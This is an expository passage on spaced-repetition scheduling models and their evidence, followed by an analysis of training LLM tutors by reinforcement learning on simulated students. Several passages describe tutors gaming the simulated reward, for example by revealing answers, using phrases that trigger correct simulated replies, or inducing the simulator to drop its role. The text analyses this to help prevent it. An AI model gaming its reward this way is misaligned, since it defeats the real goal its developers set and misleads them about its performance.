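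*DASH*, short for difficulty, ability and study history, adds together the effects of these three factors on the log odds of recall. Lindsey, Shroyer and colleagues point out in *Improving Students' Long-Term Knowledge Retention Through Personalized Review* (2014) that one student's record with one word contains very little information. If a student got a word wrong 15 days ago and right 9 days ago, those two answers aren't enough to reliably predict whether the student still knows it. DASH makes up for this by using every student's answers on every word.

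*FSRS*, the Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler, is the model built into Anki since November 2023. Its creator, Ye, writes in *The history of FSRS for Anki* that it began in 2022 as a response to a Reddit commenter who predicted that nobody would ever implement Ye's research. The current version, FSRS-7, stores a difficulty, a long-term stability and a short-term stability for each card. Its forgetting curve mixes two power-law curves, and the model's 34 weights can be refitted to each user's reviews.

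### How well the models predict recall

Settles and Meeder tested half-life regression on 12.9 million records of Duolingo users practicing words. On average, its predictions differed from the actual share of right answers by 0.128, compared with 0.235 for Leitner's system and 0.445 for Pimsleur's. Predicting the average recall rate of 85.9 percent every time gave an error of 0.175, so both older methods did worse than using no model.

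This measure makes half-life regression look better than it is. Randazzo and Campbell's *Evaluating Memory Models* explains that a model can get a lower absolute error by predicting 0 or 1 instead of its actual estimate. A program that always predicted perfect recall on Duolingo would have had an error of about 1 − 0.859 = 0.141, only slightly worse than half-life regression. Settles and Meeder also measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a word the learner remembered than to one the learner forgot. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Half-life regression scored 0.538 and Leitner's system scored 0.542.

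A better measure is *log loss*, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. A prediction of 90 percent adds 0.11 if the learner remembers and 2.30 if the learner forgets. Randazzo and Campbell prove that a prediction gets the best expected score when it matches the model's true estimate. But scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable. If learners remember 90 percent of the time, a model that always predicts 90 percent already scores 0.325.

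In October 2026, Schill compared FSRS-7 with SBD, a new model with only seven weights, on reviews by Anki users whose data was not used in the initial fitting. Lower is better for log loss and calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual recall rates in groups of reviews), while higher is better for the ranking score, the measure on which half-life regression scored 0.538.

| Model | Log loss | Calibration error | Ranking score |
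|---|---|---|---|
| FSRS-7, refitted to each user | 0.324 | 0.058 | 0.752 |
| SBD, refitted to each user | 0.328 | 0.059 | 0.744 |
| FSRS-7, same weights for everyone | 0.345 | 0.090 | 0.728 |
| SBD, same weights for everyone | 0.347 | 0.088 | 0.722 |

Refitting the model to each user improves predictions much more than the 27 extra weights do. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in almost 600,000 answers from a school Spanish course. DASH, which estimates student ability and word difficulty, predicted recall better than an ACT-R model that lacked those estimates. Two variants of DASH that represented study history differently, one using an approach borrowed from ACT-R, did about as well as the original. So accounting for the learner and the item seems to matter more than the exact form of the memory model.

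SuperMemo, the company behind a competing algorithm, disputes these comparisons. It argues that log loss and ranking scores are the wrong way to measure calibration, and promotes its own metric. It has a commercial interest in the question and doesn't publish the full definition of its current algorithm. Calibration alone is also a poor test, since a program that predicts a learner's average recall rate for every card can be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing what to review. Ye stopped relying on calibration graphs after finding that a model could produce good graphs without making good predictions.

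Schill raises the more basic problem that existing programs chose the intervals in the logs, so the data for both fitting and testing cover a narrow range. A new scheduler has to consider intervals outside that range. In the example above, data from a program that always schedules reviews at about 90 percent recall can't distinguish the two curves, even though one predicts more than twice as much recall as the other after 30 days.

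### From a model to a schedule

The simplest rule is to review an item when its predicted recall falls to the target. With an exponential curve, the interval is

t = −h × log₂(target)

For a half-life of 10 days, a recall target of 95 percent gives a review interval of 0.74 days, 90 percent gives 1.52 days and 70 percent gives 5.1 days. If each successful review doubles the half-life, it also doubles the next interval. A lower target means fewer reviews, but learners forget more often and may take longer to answer, so the most efficient target depends on answer time as well as recall.

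Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, replace the threshold with a review rate. Their program reviews an item at random moments, at a rate of u times per day, and tries to minimize the total over time of

½(1 − m)² + ½q·u²

where m is the current probability of recall and q sets the cost of frequent reviews. They treat this as a problem in optimal control. Let J be the lowest expected cost still to come. It is worth raising the review rate until the cost of a further increase, q·u, equals the expected saving from a review:

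u = (J now − expected J after a review) / q

Tabibian and colleagues' solution implies that this saving is √q × (1 − m), which gives a rule they call MEMORIZE:

u = (1 − m) / √q

The review rate is therefore proportional to the probability that the learner has forgotten the item. With q = 1, an item with a 90 percent chance of recall has a review rate of 0.1 per day, and one with a 50 percent chance has a rate of 0.5 per day. When there are many items, the rule applies to each separately.

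The rule is suspicious because it gives two items at 90 percent recall the same review rate, even if the learner will forget one within a day and the other within a year. When the rule is substituted into Tabibian and colleagues' equation for J, the terms for forgetting and reviewing cancel out, so J can't depend on m or on time. The expected reduction in future cost, √q × (1 − m), would then have to come entirely from failed reviews, each lowering that cost by √q. But in their model a failed review makes the item fade faster, so the objective would have to reward faster forgetting. MEMORIZE is therefore better seen as a reasonable rule of thumb than as the proven optimum for learners who want to remember.

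Another approach gives each item a finish line. Ye, Su and Cao (2022), in *A Stochastic Shortest Path Algorithm for Optimizing Spaced Repetition Scheduling*, look for the cheapest sequence of reviews that raises an item's half-life to a chosen level. As *SSP-MMC Algorithm* explains, the item then leaves the schedule. This is like planning the shortest route when each step has a random outcome. If V(h) is the lowest expected cost from half-life h, then V is 0 at the goal, and everywhere else

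V(h) = min over t of [review cost + p × V(h after a right answer) + (1 − p) × V(h after a wrong answer)]

where p is the probability of recall after an interval of t. A computer can divide the possible half-lives into small steps and repeat this calculation until V stops changing.

Suppose an item must move up three levels, and any wrong answer sends it back to the bottom. After a short interval, the learner remembers it 95 percent of the time, and a correct answer moves it up one level. After a long interval, the learner remembers it 70 percent of the time, and a correct answer moves it up two levels, or one if only one remains.

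| Plan | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Always wait a short time | 3.3 |
| Always wait a long time | 3.5 |
| Wait a long time at first, then a short time once one level remains | 2.6 |

The best plan allows a higher risk of a wrong answer when the learner has no progress to lose, and a lower risk near the goal. A scheduler with one fixed target retention can't vary the risk this way.

Ye, Su and Cao built their memory model from 220 million logged reviews and report a 12.6 percent improvement over the best earlier methods. The vocabulary app MaiMemo uses their scheduler. A follow-up study, *Optimizing Spaced Repetition Schedule by Capturing the Dynamics of Memory*, reports 17 percent less review effort than several alternatives, based on logs and simulated learners. Simulations can favor a scheduler that shares the simulated learner's memory model. In *What would an ideal spaced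 repetition simulator consist of*, Ye warns that an optimal schedule can overfit its model and perform dramatically worse when the learner's memory differs slightly from it.

*Teaching Multiple Concepts to a Forgetful Learner* (Hunziker et al., 2019) adds forgetting to the theory of machine teaching. While the teacher covers one concept, the learner may forget the others, so the teacher has to divide limited lesson time among all the concepts. *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize* (Upadhyay, Lancashire et al., 2021) lists this approach among the methods with optimality guarantees under simplified models of the learner.

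### When the assumed half-life is wrong

If a program assumes a half-life of 10 days and its target is 90 percent, it schedules a review after 1.52 days. If the half-life is really 5 days, the probability of recall at that point is

2^(−1.52/5) = 81 percent

Recall at the review is the target recall raised to the power (assumed half-life / true half-life). With a 90 percent target, recall drops to 73 percent if the assumed half-life is three times too long. If the assumed half-life is half the true one, recall is 95 percent, but the first review comes after half the necessary wait.

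Logged answers can correct the mistake, but it takes many of them. A right answer after 1.52 days is only slightly less likely with a half-life of 5 days than with one of 10. If learners get 81 of 100 comparable reviews right at that interval, the best estimate of the half-life is

h = −1.52 / log₂(0.81) = 5.0 days

and the program would schedule the next such review after 0.76 days. Even with 100 answers, plausible half-lives range from about 3.4 to 8.8 days. This is another reason to pool data from many words and learners, as DASH does.

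Small mistakes can compound if they aren't corrected. Suppose each successful review doubles the half-life, but the program schedules reviews as if the half-life tripled. If the learner keeps answering correctly, the probability of recall at successive reviews falls from 90 percent to 85, 79, 70 and 59. A program that logs answers can detect that learners are forgetting more than predicted, but a recorded course like Pimsleur's can't.

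### Does better scheduling improve learning?

In Atkinson's 1972 vocabulary experiment, using a detailed memory model to choose which words to practice roughly doubled students' test scores compared with random practice. This remains one of the clearest randomized comparisons, but the model only chose the order of words within a single study session, whereas modern schedulers spread reviews over weeks or months.

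Lindsey and colleagues tested a scheduler over a whole semester with 179 eighth-grade students of Spanish. They randomly assigned a third of each chapter's words and sentences to each of three methods, so each student learned with all three. *Massed* review covered the current chapter, *generic spaced* review covered the previous one, and *personalized* review used DASH to choose from everything so far. Each item got about eight reviews on average under every method. Items in the personalized condition did better on both final exams by these amounts, with the effect size in standard deviations in parentheses:

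| Exam | Compared with massed review | Compared with generic spaced review |
|---|---|---|
| End of the semester | 12.4% (1.38) | 8.3% (1.05) |
| 28 days later | 16.5% (1.42) | 10.0% (0.88) |

This is strong evidence that the personalized schedule worked, especially as students spent only about 10 percent of their course time on the flashcards. The effect sizes come from comparisons within the same students, so they are probably larger than they would be between separate groups.

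The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the memory model. Personalized reviews of an item were 4.7 days apart on average, compared with 1.7 days for generic review, and only the personalized method returned to chapters from much earlier in the semester. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this confound. They argue that reviewing old material indiscriminately would probably not have helped, because it would have taken time from newer material, but they didn't test such a schedule.

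Upadhyay and colleagues ran a much larger trial with about 50,700 people in Germany using an app to study for the written driving test. The app randomly assigned each learner to one of three ways of choosing questions: an algorithm based on MEMORIZE, repeated passes through the questions from easy to hard, or random selection. Learners decided when and how long to study.

With the algorithm, the median forgetting rate was about 48 percent lower than with random questions and 40 percent lower than with the easy-to-hard order. A 40 percent lower rate implies a half-life about two thirds longer, which matches the paper's main claim that people remembered the content about 69 percent longer.

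But this comparison is weaker than a randomized trial, because Upadhyay and colleagues excluded everyone who used the app for less than two days, and people in the algorithm's group were more likely to quit that early. The analysis covers 1,564 of the 10,151 people assigned to the algorithm, 7,582 of 34,029 in the easy-to-hard group and 2,335 of 13,600 in the random group. If the algorithm drove away weaker or less motivated learners, those who remained would have looked better even if the algorithm didn't help them remember.

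The measure of forgetting is another weakness. Upadhyay and colleagues calculate it as

−ln(share of right answers) / time since the previous review

This gives the same value at every interval only if forgetting is exponential. On the power-law curve in the earlier table, the same memory has a rate of 0.069 per day when tested after 1.52 days and 0.039 when tested after 30 days. A schedule with longer gaps before the final test can therefore seem to reduce forgetting without changing memory. The researchers compared items with similar numbers of reviews over similar periods, but the final gaps could still differ. An exam at a fixed date, as in the Spanish course, avoids the problem.

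Tabibian and colleagues used the same measure to analyze two weeks of Duolingo logs. Users didn't always review words when the app suggested, so some review histories happened to resemble MEMORIZE, while others looked more like a threshold rule or a constant review rate. Forgetting rates were lower for the histories that resembled MEMORIZE. Individual users also tended to forget less when they followed its pattern more closely, so differences between users are a less likely explanation. But people choose when to review for reasons that may also affect their memory, and statistical controls can't rule out that influence as fully as random assignment could.

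In another experiment, reported in *Optimizing practice scheduling requires quantitative tracking of individual item performance*, Eglington and Pavlik (2020) used a memory model to schedule the practice that would produce the most learning per unit of study time. People recalled up to 40 percent more items with these schedules than in the comparison conditions. That figure is the largest difference, not the average.

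None of these studies compares today's leading algorithms with one another, and Schill notes that the literature has no live randomized tests that do. The benchmark results therefore don't show that people learn more with FSRS-7 than with a simpler model.

Two randomized tests at Duolingo show that prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to usefulness, although they measured how often people used the app rather than how much they learned. In the first, with almost a million students, Settles and Meeder replaced Leitner's system with half-life regression, which had cut the prediction error nearly in half. The share of users who returned the next day hardly changed, and the share who returned to practice fell by 7.3 percent. In the second, with 3.3 million students, they removed the model's difficulty weights for individual words. Average prediction error had been the same with and without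 these weights, yet next-day returns rose by 12 percent. Some of the weights had made the app show certain words as nearly forgotten no matter how often people practiced them, and users had complained.

### A forgiving problem, and a narrow one

Spaced repetition suits machine teaching unusually well because mistakes do little harm. A badly timed flashcard still shows the right answer, unlike the badly tuned lesson in the bus example, which left the learner with a false belief. Reviewing too early mostly wastes a few seconds, and reviewing too late usually means relearning the item. The program also gets feedback on recall, which it is meant to improve, and learners repeat the same small task so often that the program can collect enough data to correct its model.

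The same simplicity limits what these models can optimize. Most treat items as independent, so a review affects only the item reviewed. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that reviewing one item may also affect memory for others. For example, learning one form of a Spanish verb may help with the next, while similar words may be confused with each other. KARL, a scheduler described in *Memdora* (2026), uses the text of the cards to account for related meanings, which improved its accuracy on 123,143 study logs. *DAS3H* (2019) extends DASH from individual flashcards to skills.

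Students can also recall an answer without understanding it. Someone who can translate a word on a flashcard may not be able to use it in conversation. If the program rewards only right answers on the cards, it gives no added weight to explanations or varied examples that would help learners apply what they know. The experiments above mostly tested the material people had practiced, so they provide little evidence about how well people can apply it in new situations.

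The models also leave out motivation. Ye points out that real users skip days, get tired, press "good" on every card or quit, and suggests that a good scheduler should help people keep going as well as reduce their theoretical workload. In the driving-test trial, learners in the algorithm's group who made it past the start were about 50 percent more likely to come back after four to seven days than those with random questions. With the simple easy-to-hard order, which uses no memory model, they were 48 percent more likely to come back.

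## What the theory implies for tutors trained on simulated students

Flashcard programs can correct their memory models with more than a billion real reviews. Developers of conversational tutors have far less data on what people learn from a conversation. Some of them therefore train the tutor, a large language model, on a simulated student, usually another language model instructed to act like a pupil. The two hold many conversations, a program scores each one, and *reinforcement learning* adjusts the tutor to make messages that led to high scores more likely. For example, *PEARL* (2026) trains a tutor that teaches by asking questions. Its simulated student separates what a pupil understands from what the pupil decides to do.

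### The simulator is the learner model

Training of this kind is a machine teaching problem:

| Machine teaching | Training a conversational tutor |
|---|---|
| Learner model | The simulated student |
| Inputs | The tutor's side of the conversation |
| Target | The skill the student should end up with |
| Distance from the target | Points missed on a later test |
| Cost | The student's time, or the number of messages |

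The teaching is adaptive, because a tutor is a rule for choosing the next message from the conversation so far. Training looks for the tutor π with the highest value of

S(π) = average test score after the conversation − average score before it − cost

The theory applies only loosely to tutors because Zhu's teacher can only provide examples, while a tutor can write anything, including the answer. If the test repeats a problem from the conversation, a tutor can get full marks by revealing the answer, so the test needs new problems. Even then, some phrase may happen to make one simulator answer correctly without explaining anything. Such a phrase means nothing to a real student and works like the private codes that theorists of collusion wanted to exclude.

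Machine teaching also assumes that the learner hasn't reached the target yet. But a language model playing a pupil who can't subtract can itself subtract. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes these models as unable to truly "unknow" what they know. The tutor may therefore succeed just by getting the model to drop its role, without teaching the skill that a real pupil would have to acquire.

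### When the best tutor in simulation is good in reality

Let R(π) be the average gain of real students with tutor π. Suppose that S(π) and R(π) differ by at most e for every tutor that training could produce. Let a be the tutor with the highest simulated gain and b the tutor with the highest real gain. Then

R(a) ≥ S(a) − e ≥ S(b) − e ≥ R(b) − 2e

The first and last steps use the assumption about e, and the middle step holds because a has the highest simulated gain. If e is 3 points on a 100-point test, the tutor chosen by simulation gives real students a gain at most 6 points below the best tutor's. The gap can reach 6 points, for example when both tutors have a simulated gain of 7 but the chosen one has a real gain of 4 and the other has a real gain of 10.

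An error that is the same for every tutor does no harm, because

R(b) − R(a) ≤ [S(a) − R(a)] − [S(b) − R(b)]

If a simulator overrates every tutor by 20 points, the best tutor still ranks first. The wrong tutor can rank first when the simulator overrates some tutors more than others.

The guarantee can be too weak to be useful. If the best possible tutor would beat a good teacher's fixed lesson by 5 points and e is 3, the tutor chosen in simulation could still be 1 point worse than that lesson.

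The assumption is also hard to check, because it applies to every tutor that training might produce. A developer can compare the simulator with recordings of real lessons, but those recordings come from existing tutors, and training is meant to find new ones.

### Training seeks out the simulator's mistakes

Suppose a simulator scores 100 equally good tutors, each with an independent, normally distributed error. The error's standard deviation is 0.2, measured in standard deviations of students' test scores. The highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 times the error's standard deviation, so the top-scoring tutor appears on average 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 better than it is. That is more than three times the real gain of 0.15 from adaptive practice in the Taipei programming course. The top-scoring tutor would appear 0.31 too good with 10 tutors and 0.77 too good with 10,000.

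If the tutors differ in real quality, picking the winner still helps, but much less than it seems to. If their real quality has a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner appears 0.56 better than the average tutor but is really about 0.11 better. The truly best of the 100 would be 0.25 better than average.

Running more simulated conversations reduces only the error in a tutor's score that comes from chance. If the simulator responds too well to a certain style of teaching, a tutor with that style will get an inflated score every time.

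Reinforcement learning goes further than choosing from a list, because it changes the tutor step by step to raise the simulated score. That score is the real gain plus the simulator's error, and the training algorithm can't separate the two. Once real improvements become hard to find, it may be easier to raise the score by increasing the error.

In a Stanford student project, Bora found a similar effect in a tutor trained on logged data. One training method changed only about 11 percent of the tutor's behavior, but the tutor's estimated value rose by 60 percent. Bora concludes that most of this rise was an overestimate, partly because the estimate for a baseline that stayed within the range of the logged data was not inflated in this way.

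### How closely simulated students match real ones

The 2e bound depends on how a simulated student responds to different tutor actions. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) call the realism of these responses interventional fidelity, and distinguish it from realistic mistakes and a realistic level of knowledge. Most studies measure the other two, which are easier to compare with existing records.

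In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 online conversations between middle school students and human math tutors. In 382 of them, they had simulators write the student's next message at each turn and compared it with what the student really wrote. Some simulators were language models given only instructions. Others were *fine-tuned*, meaning they were trained further on real students' messages.

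| Simulator | Same type of message | Right or wrong as the student was | Same error, when the student made one | Similarity of knowledge change (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple instructions | 50% | 59% | 2% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the real student's behavior in that conversation | 51% | 68% | 19% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 66% | 56% | 8% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned and then trained to score well on these measures | 68% | 58% | 5% | 0.88 |

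Fine-tuning small models on real messages helped more than giving a much larger model better instructions. But no simulator reproduced students' errors well, even when its instructions revealed how the student had behaved. The figures for knowledge change are the least certain, because they rely on another model's estimate of what each message shows about the student's skills, and no human rater checked them.

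A training simulator is good enough if it makes typical mistakes about as often as real students do, even if it can't predict every message they write. The models given only instructions failed this easier test too, because they gave too many correct answers. The fine-tuned models came closer to the real mix of right and wrong answers, but their replies were too short and too similar from one student to the next.

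Simulators may also be least accurate where students most need help. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that as problems got harder for students, the simulated errors became more varied but less like those of real students.

### Pupils who know too much

In November 2026, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska published *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, a study of simulated pupils that teachers use for practice. Each pupil's profile listed what it knew and which misconceptions it should keep. The researchers examined 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile. The most common departure was showing knowledge or using a method that the pupil shouldn't have had. This accounted for 67 percent of departures in a subtraction lesson, 55 percent in a science lesson and 37 percent in an addition lesson.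 Because every conversation in the sample contained a departure, we can't use these figures to estimate how often such pupils depart from their profiles.

Xu and colleagues then recreated situations in which GPT-5.3-chat had revealed too much. When they gave the model only the teacher's last question, it did so again in 62 percent of the subtraction cases. When they included the earlier conversation, the rate rose to between 70 and 90 percent, depending on how they supplied that conversation. In science, the rate rose from 22 percent to between 33 and 47 percent. A simulator can therefore pass a test of single questions and still fail in the long conversations that tutors train on.

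More capable models generally kept to their profiles better. But the comparison somewhat favors models other than GPT-5.3-chat, because GPT-5.3-chat had already failed in every case tested. Giving GPT-5.5 more time to reason made it slightly worse at staying in role when it had the conversation's history.

### Students who learn from any correction

A student with a misconception should benefit more from an explanation of that misconception than from an explanation of some other one. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with seven language models. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer, and then received one of three kinds of feedback. The feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer, addressed a different misconception, or said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers scored how selectively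 the model corrected itself:

selective flip score = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

Here F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the model switched to the correct answer after the right diagnosis, a wrong diagnosis and no diagnosis. A score of 1 means that only the right diagnosis works, and 0 means that the diagnosis makes no difference. Three of the models had these results on arithmetic problems:

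| Model | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis | Selective flip score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

A tutor that trains on a student like this has little reason to diagnose anything. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rate is only 3 percentage points higher after a perfect diagnosis than after "that's wrong". In the earlier subtraction example, each diagnostic question used time worth 5 points. If questions took as much time here, the tutor would learn to stop asking them, even though a real pupil might need the diagnosis.

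The study had no real students for comparison, and some pupils do find their own mistake once told they've made one. Do and colleagues also didn't tell the models which misconception lay behind the wrong answer. That may partly explain why stronger models did worse here but better in Xu and colleagues' study, where the pupils had explicit profiles. It can't be the whole explanation, because several of the stronger models gave reasoning that fitted the misconception when first asked to justify the wrong answer, then abandoned it after any kind of feedback.

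Fine-tuning raised the score of one small model, Qwen3-4B, by 0.56 on arithmetic problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice questions. The training examples followed the researchers' rule that students change their answer only after the right diagnosis. A model can follow this rule perfectly and still differ from real pupils, who sometimes ignore a good explanation.

*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used records of real learners instead. The researchers trained a small language model on many people's answers in chess, English writing or math, then adapted a separate copy to each of 60 learners. In chess, these copies predicted the player's actual move 51 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, with the player's history in its instructions, was right 23 percent of the time, and Maia2, a specialized model of human chess players, was right 45 percent of the time. In math, the lead over GPT-5.4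 was much smaller, at 64 percent to 61.

Their measure of how well a simulator responds to teaching is more doubtful. It counts how often the simulator gives the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance, so a simulator that always takes the hint gets a perfect score. In chess and math, language models wrote the guidance afterwards and the real learners never saw it, so nobody knows how many of them would have found the right answer with it. The models in Do and colleagues' experiment that corrected themselves after almost any feedback would score very well on this measure.

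### Students who never forget

None of these studies compares how simulated and real students forget, and Yang and colleagues leave it to future work. The omission can reverse the ranking of two tutors. Suppose students get 90 percent right at the end of a lesson with tutor A and 80 percent with tutor B, but the half-life of what they learned is 10 days with A and 30 days with B. After 30 days, A's students get

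0.90 × 2^(−30/10) = 11 percent

right, and B's students get 40 percent. A simulated student that never forgets puts A ahead by 10 points, when a test a month later would put B ahead by 29.

If the simulator leaves out forgetting, training gives the tutor no incentive to schedule reviews. Similarly, if the simulated student never gets bored and quits, the tutor won't learn to keep students motivated.

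### Tests with people

Yang and colleagues also trained a chess tutor with their simulator. The tutor saw a real player's bad move and gave advice, the simulated player chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. They compared this tutor with one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and with the same tutor before reinforcement learning. Eight competitive chess players submitted 74 sets of ratings of the advice without knowing which tutor had written it.

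| Tutor | Advice without misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | Fit to the student (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 76% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained against GPT-5.4 | 72% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained against the fitted simulator | 91% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Yang and colleagues correctly attribute the differences to the reward, but the rewards differed in more than the simulated student. The winning tutor's reward also penalized mistakes about the board and favored the intended teaching style. Those terms directly target two of the three ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the better simulator contributed. The experiment also didn't measure learning, since the raters judged the advice as experts and no student took a test.

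Few studies of conversational tutors measure learning. Of 88 papers that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured whether people learned. Only one of those 10 tested whether students could apply what they had learned to something new or still remembered it later. Adak and colleagues point out that many of the papers never set out to prove that students learn. Several of the trials that did measure learning had positive results, so the shortage of evidence doesn't mean that such tutors fail.

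The same gap exists across reinforcement learning in education. Riedmann, D'Eramo and Lugrin (2025), in *Real-World Testing Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Education*, cite a count in which 37 of 80 publications relied on simulations or existing datasets. In their own test, 56 primary school pupils used a reading app for five weeks. After each mistake, an animated owl gave encouragement, a hint or the solution. An algorithm chose the response for some pupils, and for the others the owl followed a sequence designed by experts.

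Both groups became better readers, with no significant difference between them, and motivation fell in both. The algorithm had already trained on data from the app and kept learning during the experiment. If the groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, so a modest benefit remains possible.

### Checking a tutor against several student models

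Developers often use one student model both to design a teaching policy and to predict how well it will work. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that such predictions can be too optimistic, and propose scoring every policy under several student models. The matrix has a row for each policy and a column for each model. Here is an invented example, with learning gains in standard deviations:

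| Policy | Student model A | Student model B | Student model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized for A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Optimized for B | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Optimized for C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| A teacher's fixed sequence | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Each optimized policy does best under its own model, and all three beat the teacher's sequence on average. A cautious developer would replace the teacher's sequence only with a policy that does better in every column, and only the policy optimized for C does. The policy optimized for A has the highest score in the table, but it would be the worst choice if students resembled B or C.

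Doroudi and colleagues illustrate the method with software for teaching fractions and with a concept-learning task from earlier research. They argue that it can flag policies that may not work on real students and identify promising ones.

The matrix can't reveal a mistake that all its models share. If no model forgets, every column will favor cramming. In a matrix built from the seven language models in Do and colleagues' experiment, diagnosis would look hardly worth the effort in all seven columns.

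In the earlier selection example, suppose a developer averages the scores from four simulators and picks the best of 100 equally good tutors. If the simulators' errors are independent, the winner's apparent advantage falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If half the variance of each simulator's error is common to all of them, it falls only to 0.40. Averaging an unlimited number of such simulators would lower it only to about 0.35.

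Averaging results across simulators can also hide real differences between them. In another Stanford student project, Argento and Wu trained personal finance tutors on three kinds of simulated learner. Tutors rewarded for a judge's preferences instead of quiz scores covered a wider range of concepts with two of the simulators and a narrower range with the third. Each effect was statistically significant, but the effect disappeared when the results were pooled.

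### What could make simulation safer

Training a tutor on varied simulators makes it harder for the tutor to exploit the quirks of any one of them. The simulators have to vary in ways that might change which tutor is best, such as how fast students forget, whether they know the prerequisites, how much they infer from what the tutor leaves out, and when they give up. Giving one language model ten personalities may not be enough, because the simulated students may differ in tone and still share all the model's knowledge.

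Real students' responses can narrow the range of plausible simulators, as in the work of Scarlatos and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. But a simulator that fits conversations with human tutors may mispredict how students respond to a tutor that behaves differently. Developers can reduce this risk by penalizing the tutor for moving far from the kinds of teaching in the data, though this also rules out some real improvements. They can also collect new responses from students who use the trained tutor. If real gains vary between students with a standard deviation of 1, the average gain in a sample of 100 students has a standard error of 0.1, which is small enough to detect that a simulator overestimates the chosen tutor's average gain by 0.5.

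A tutor that adapts during use can correct some of its mistakes about the individual student. In the Taipei course, the algorithm drew on students' conversations with the chatbot, and Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gains came from greater engagement. A simulator that treats every student as equally willing to continue would have missed that benefit. But the trial varied only the choice of problems, so it provides no evidence that adapting the conversation itself helps.

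A tutor can adapt only to what it can observe. Right answers can be observed immediately during a lesson, but forgetting doesn't show until weeks later. A tutor that adjusts to immediate answers may therefore give more and more help and leave students less able to work alone.

Randomized trials measure how much real students learn, and their results don't depend on a model of the student. But they are too expensive for comparing hundreds of tutors. A simple trial needs about 700 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.15 standard deviations, although adjusting for earlier test scores can reduce that number. Simulation is therefore most useful for finding faults in tutors and choosing a few candidates for a trial.

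The choice of comparison matters as much as the size of the trial. Riedmann and colleagues cite a review in which 21 of 36 experiments found that a reinforcement learning policy significantly beat every alternative tested. But in 71 percent of the successful cases, the alternatives were random teaching or other learned policies without a strong record. A school considering a tutor needs to know whether its students would do better than students taught with a good existing lesson when they solve new problems without the tutor some weeks later.
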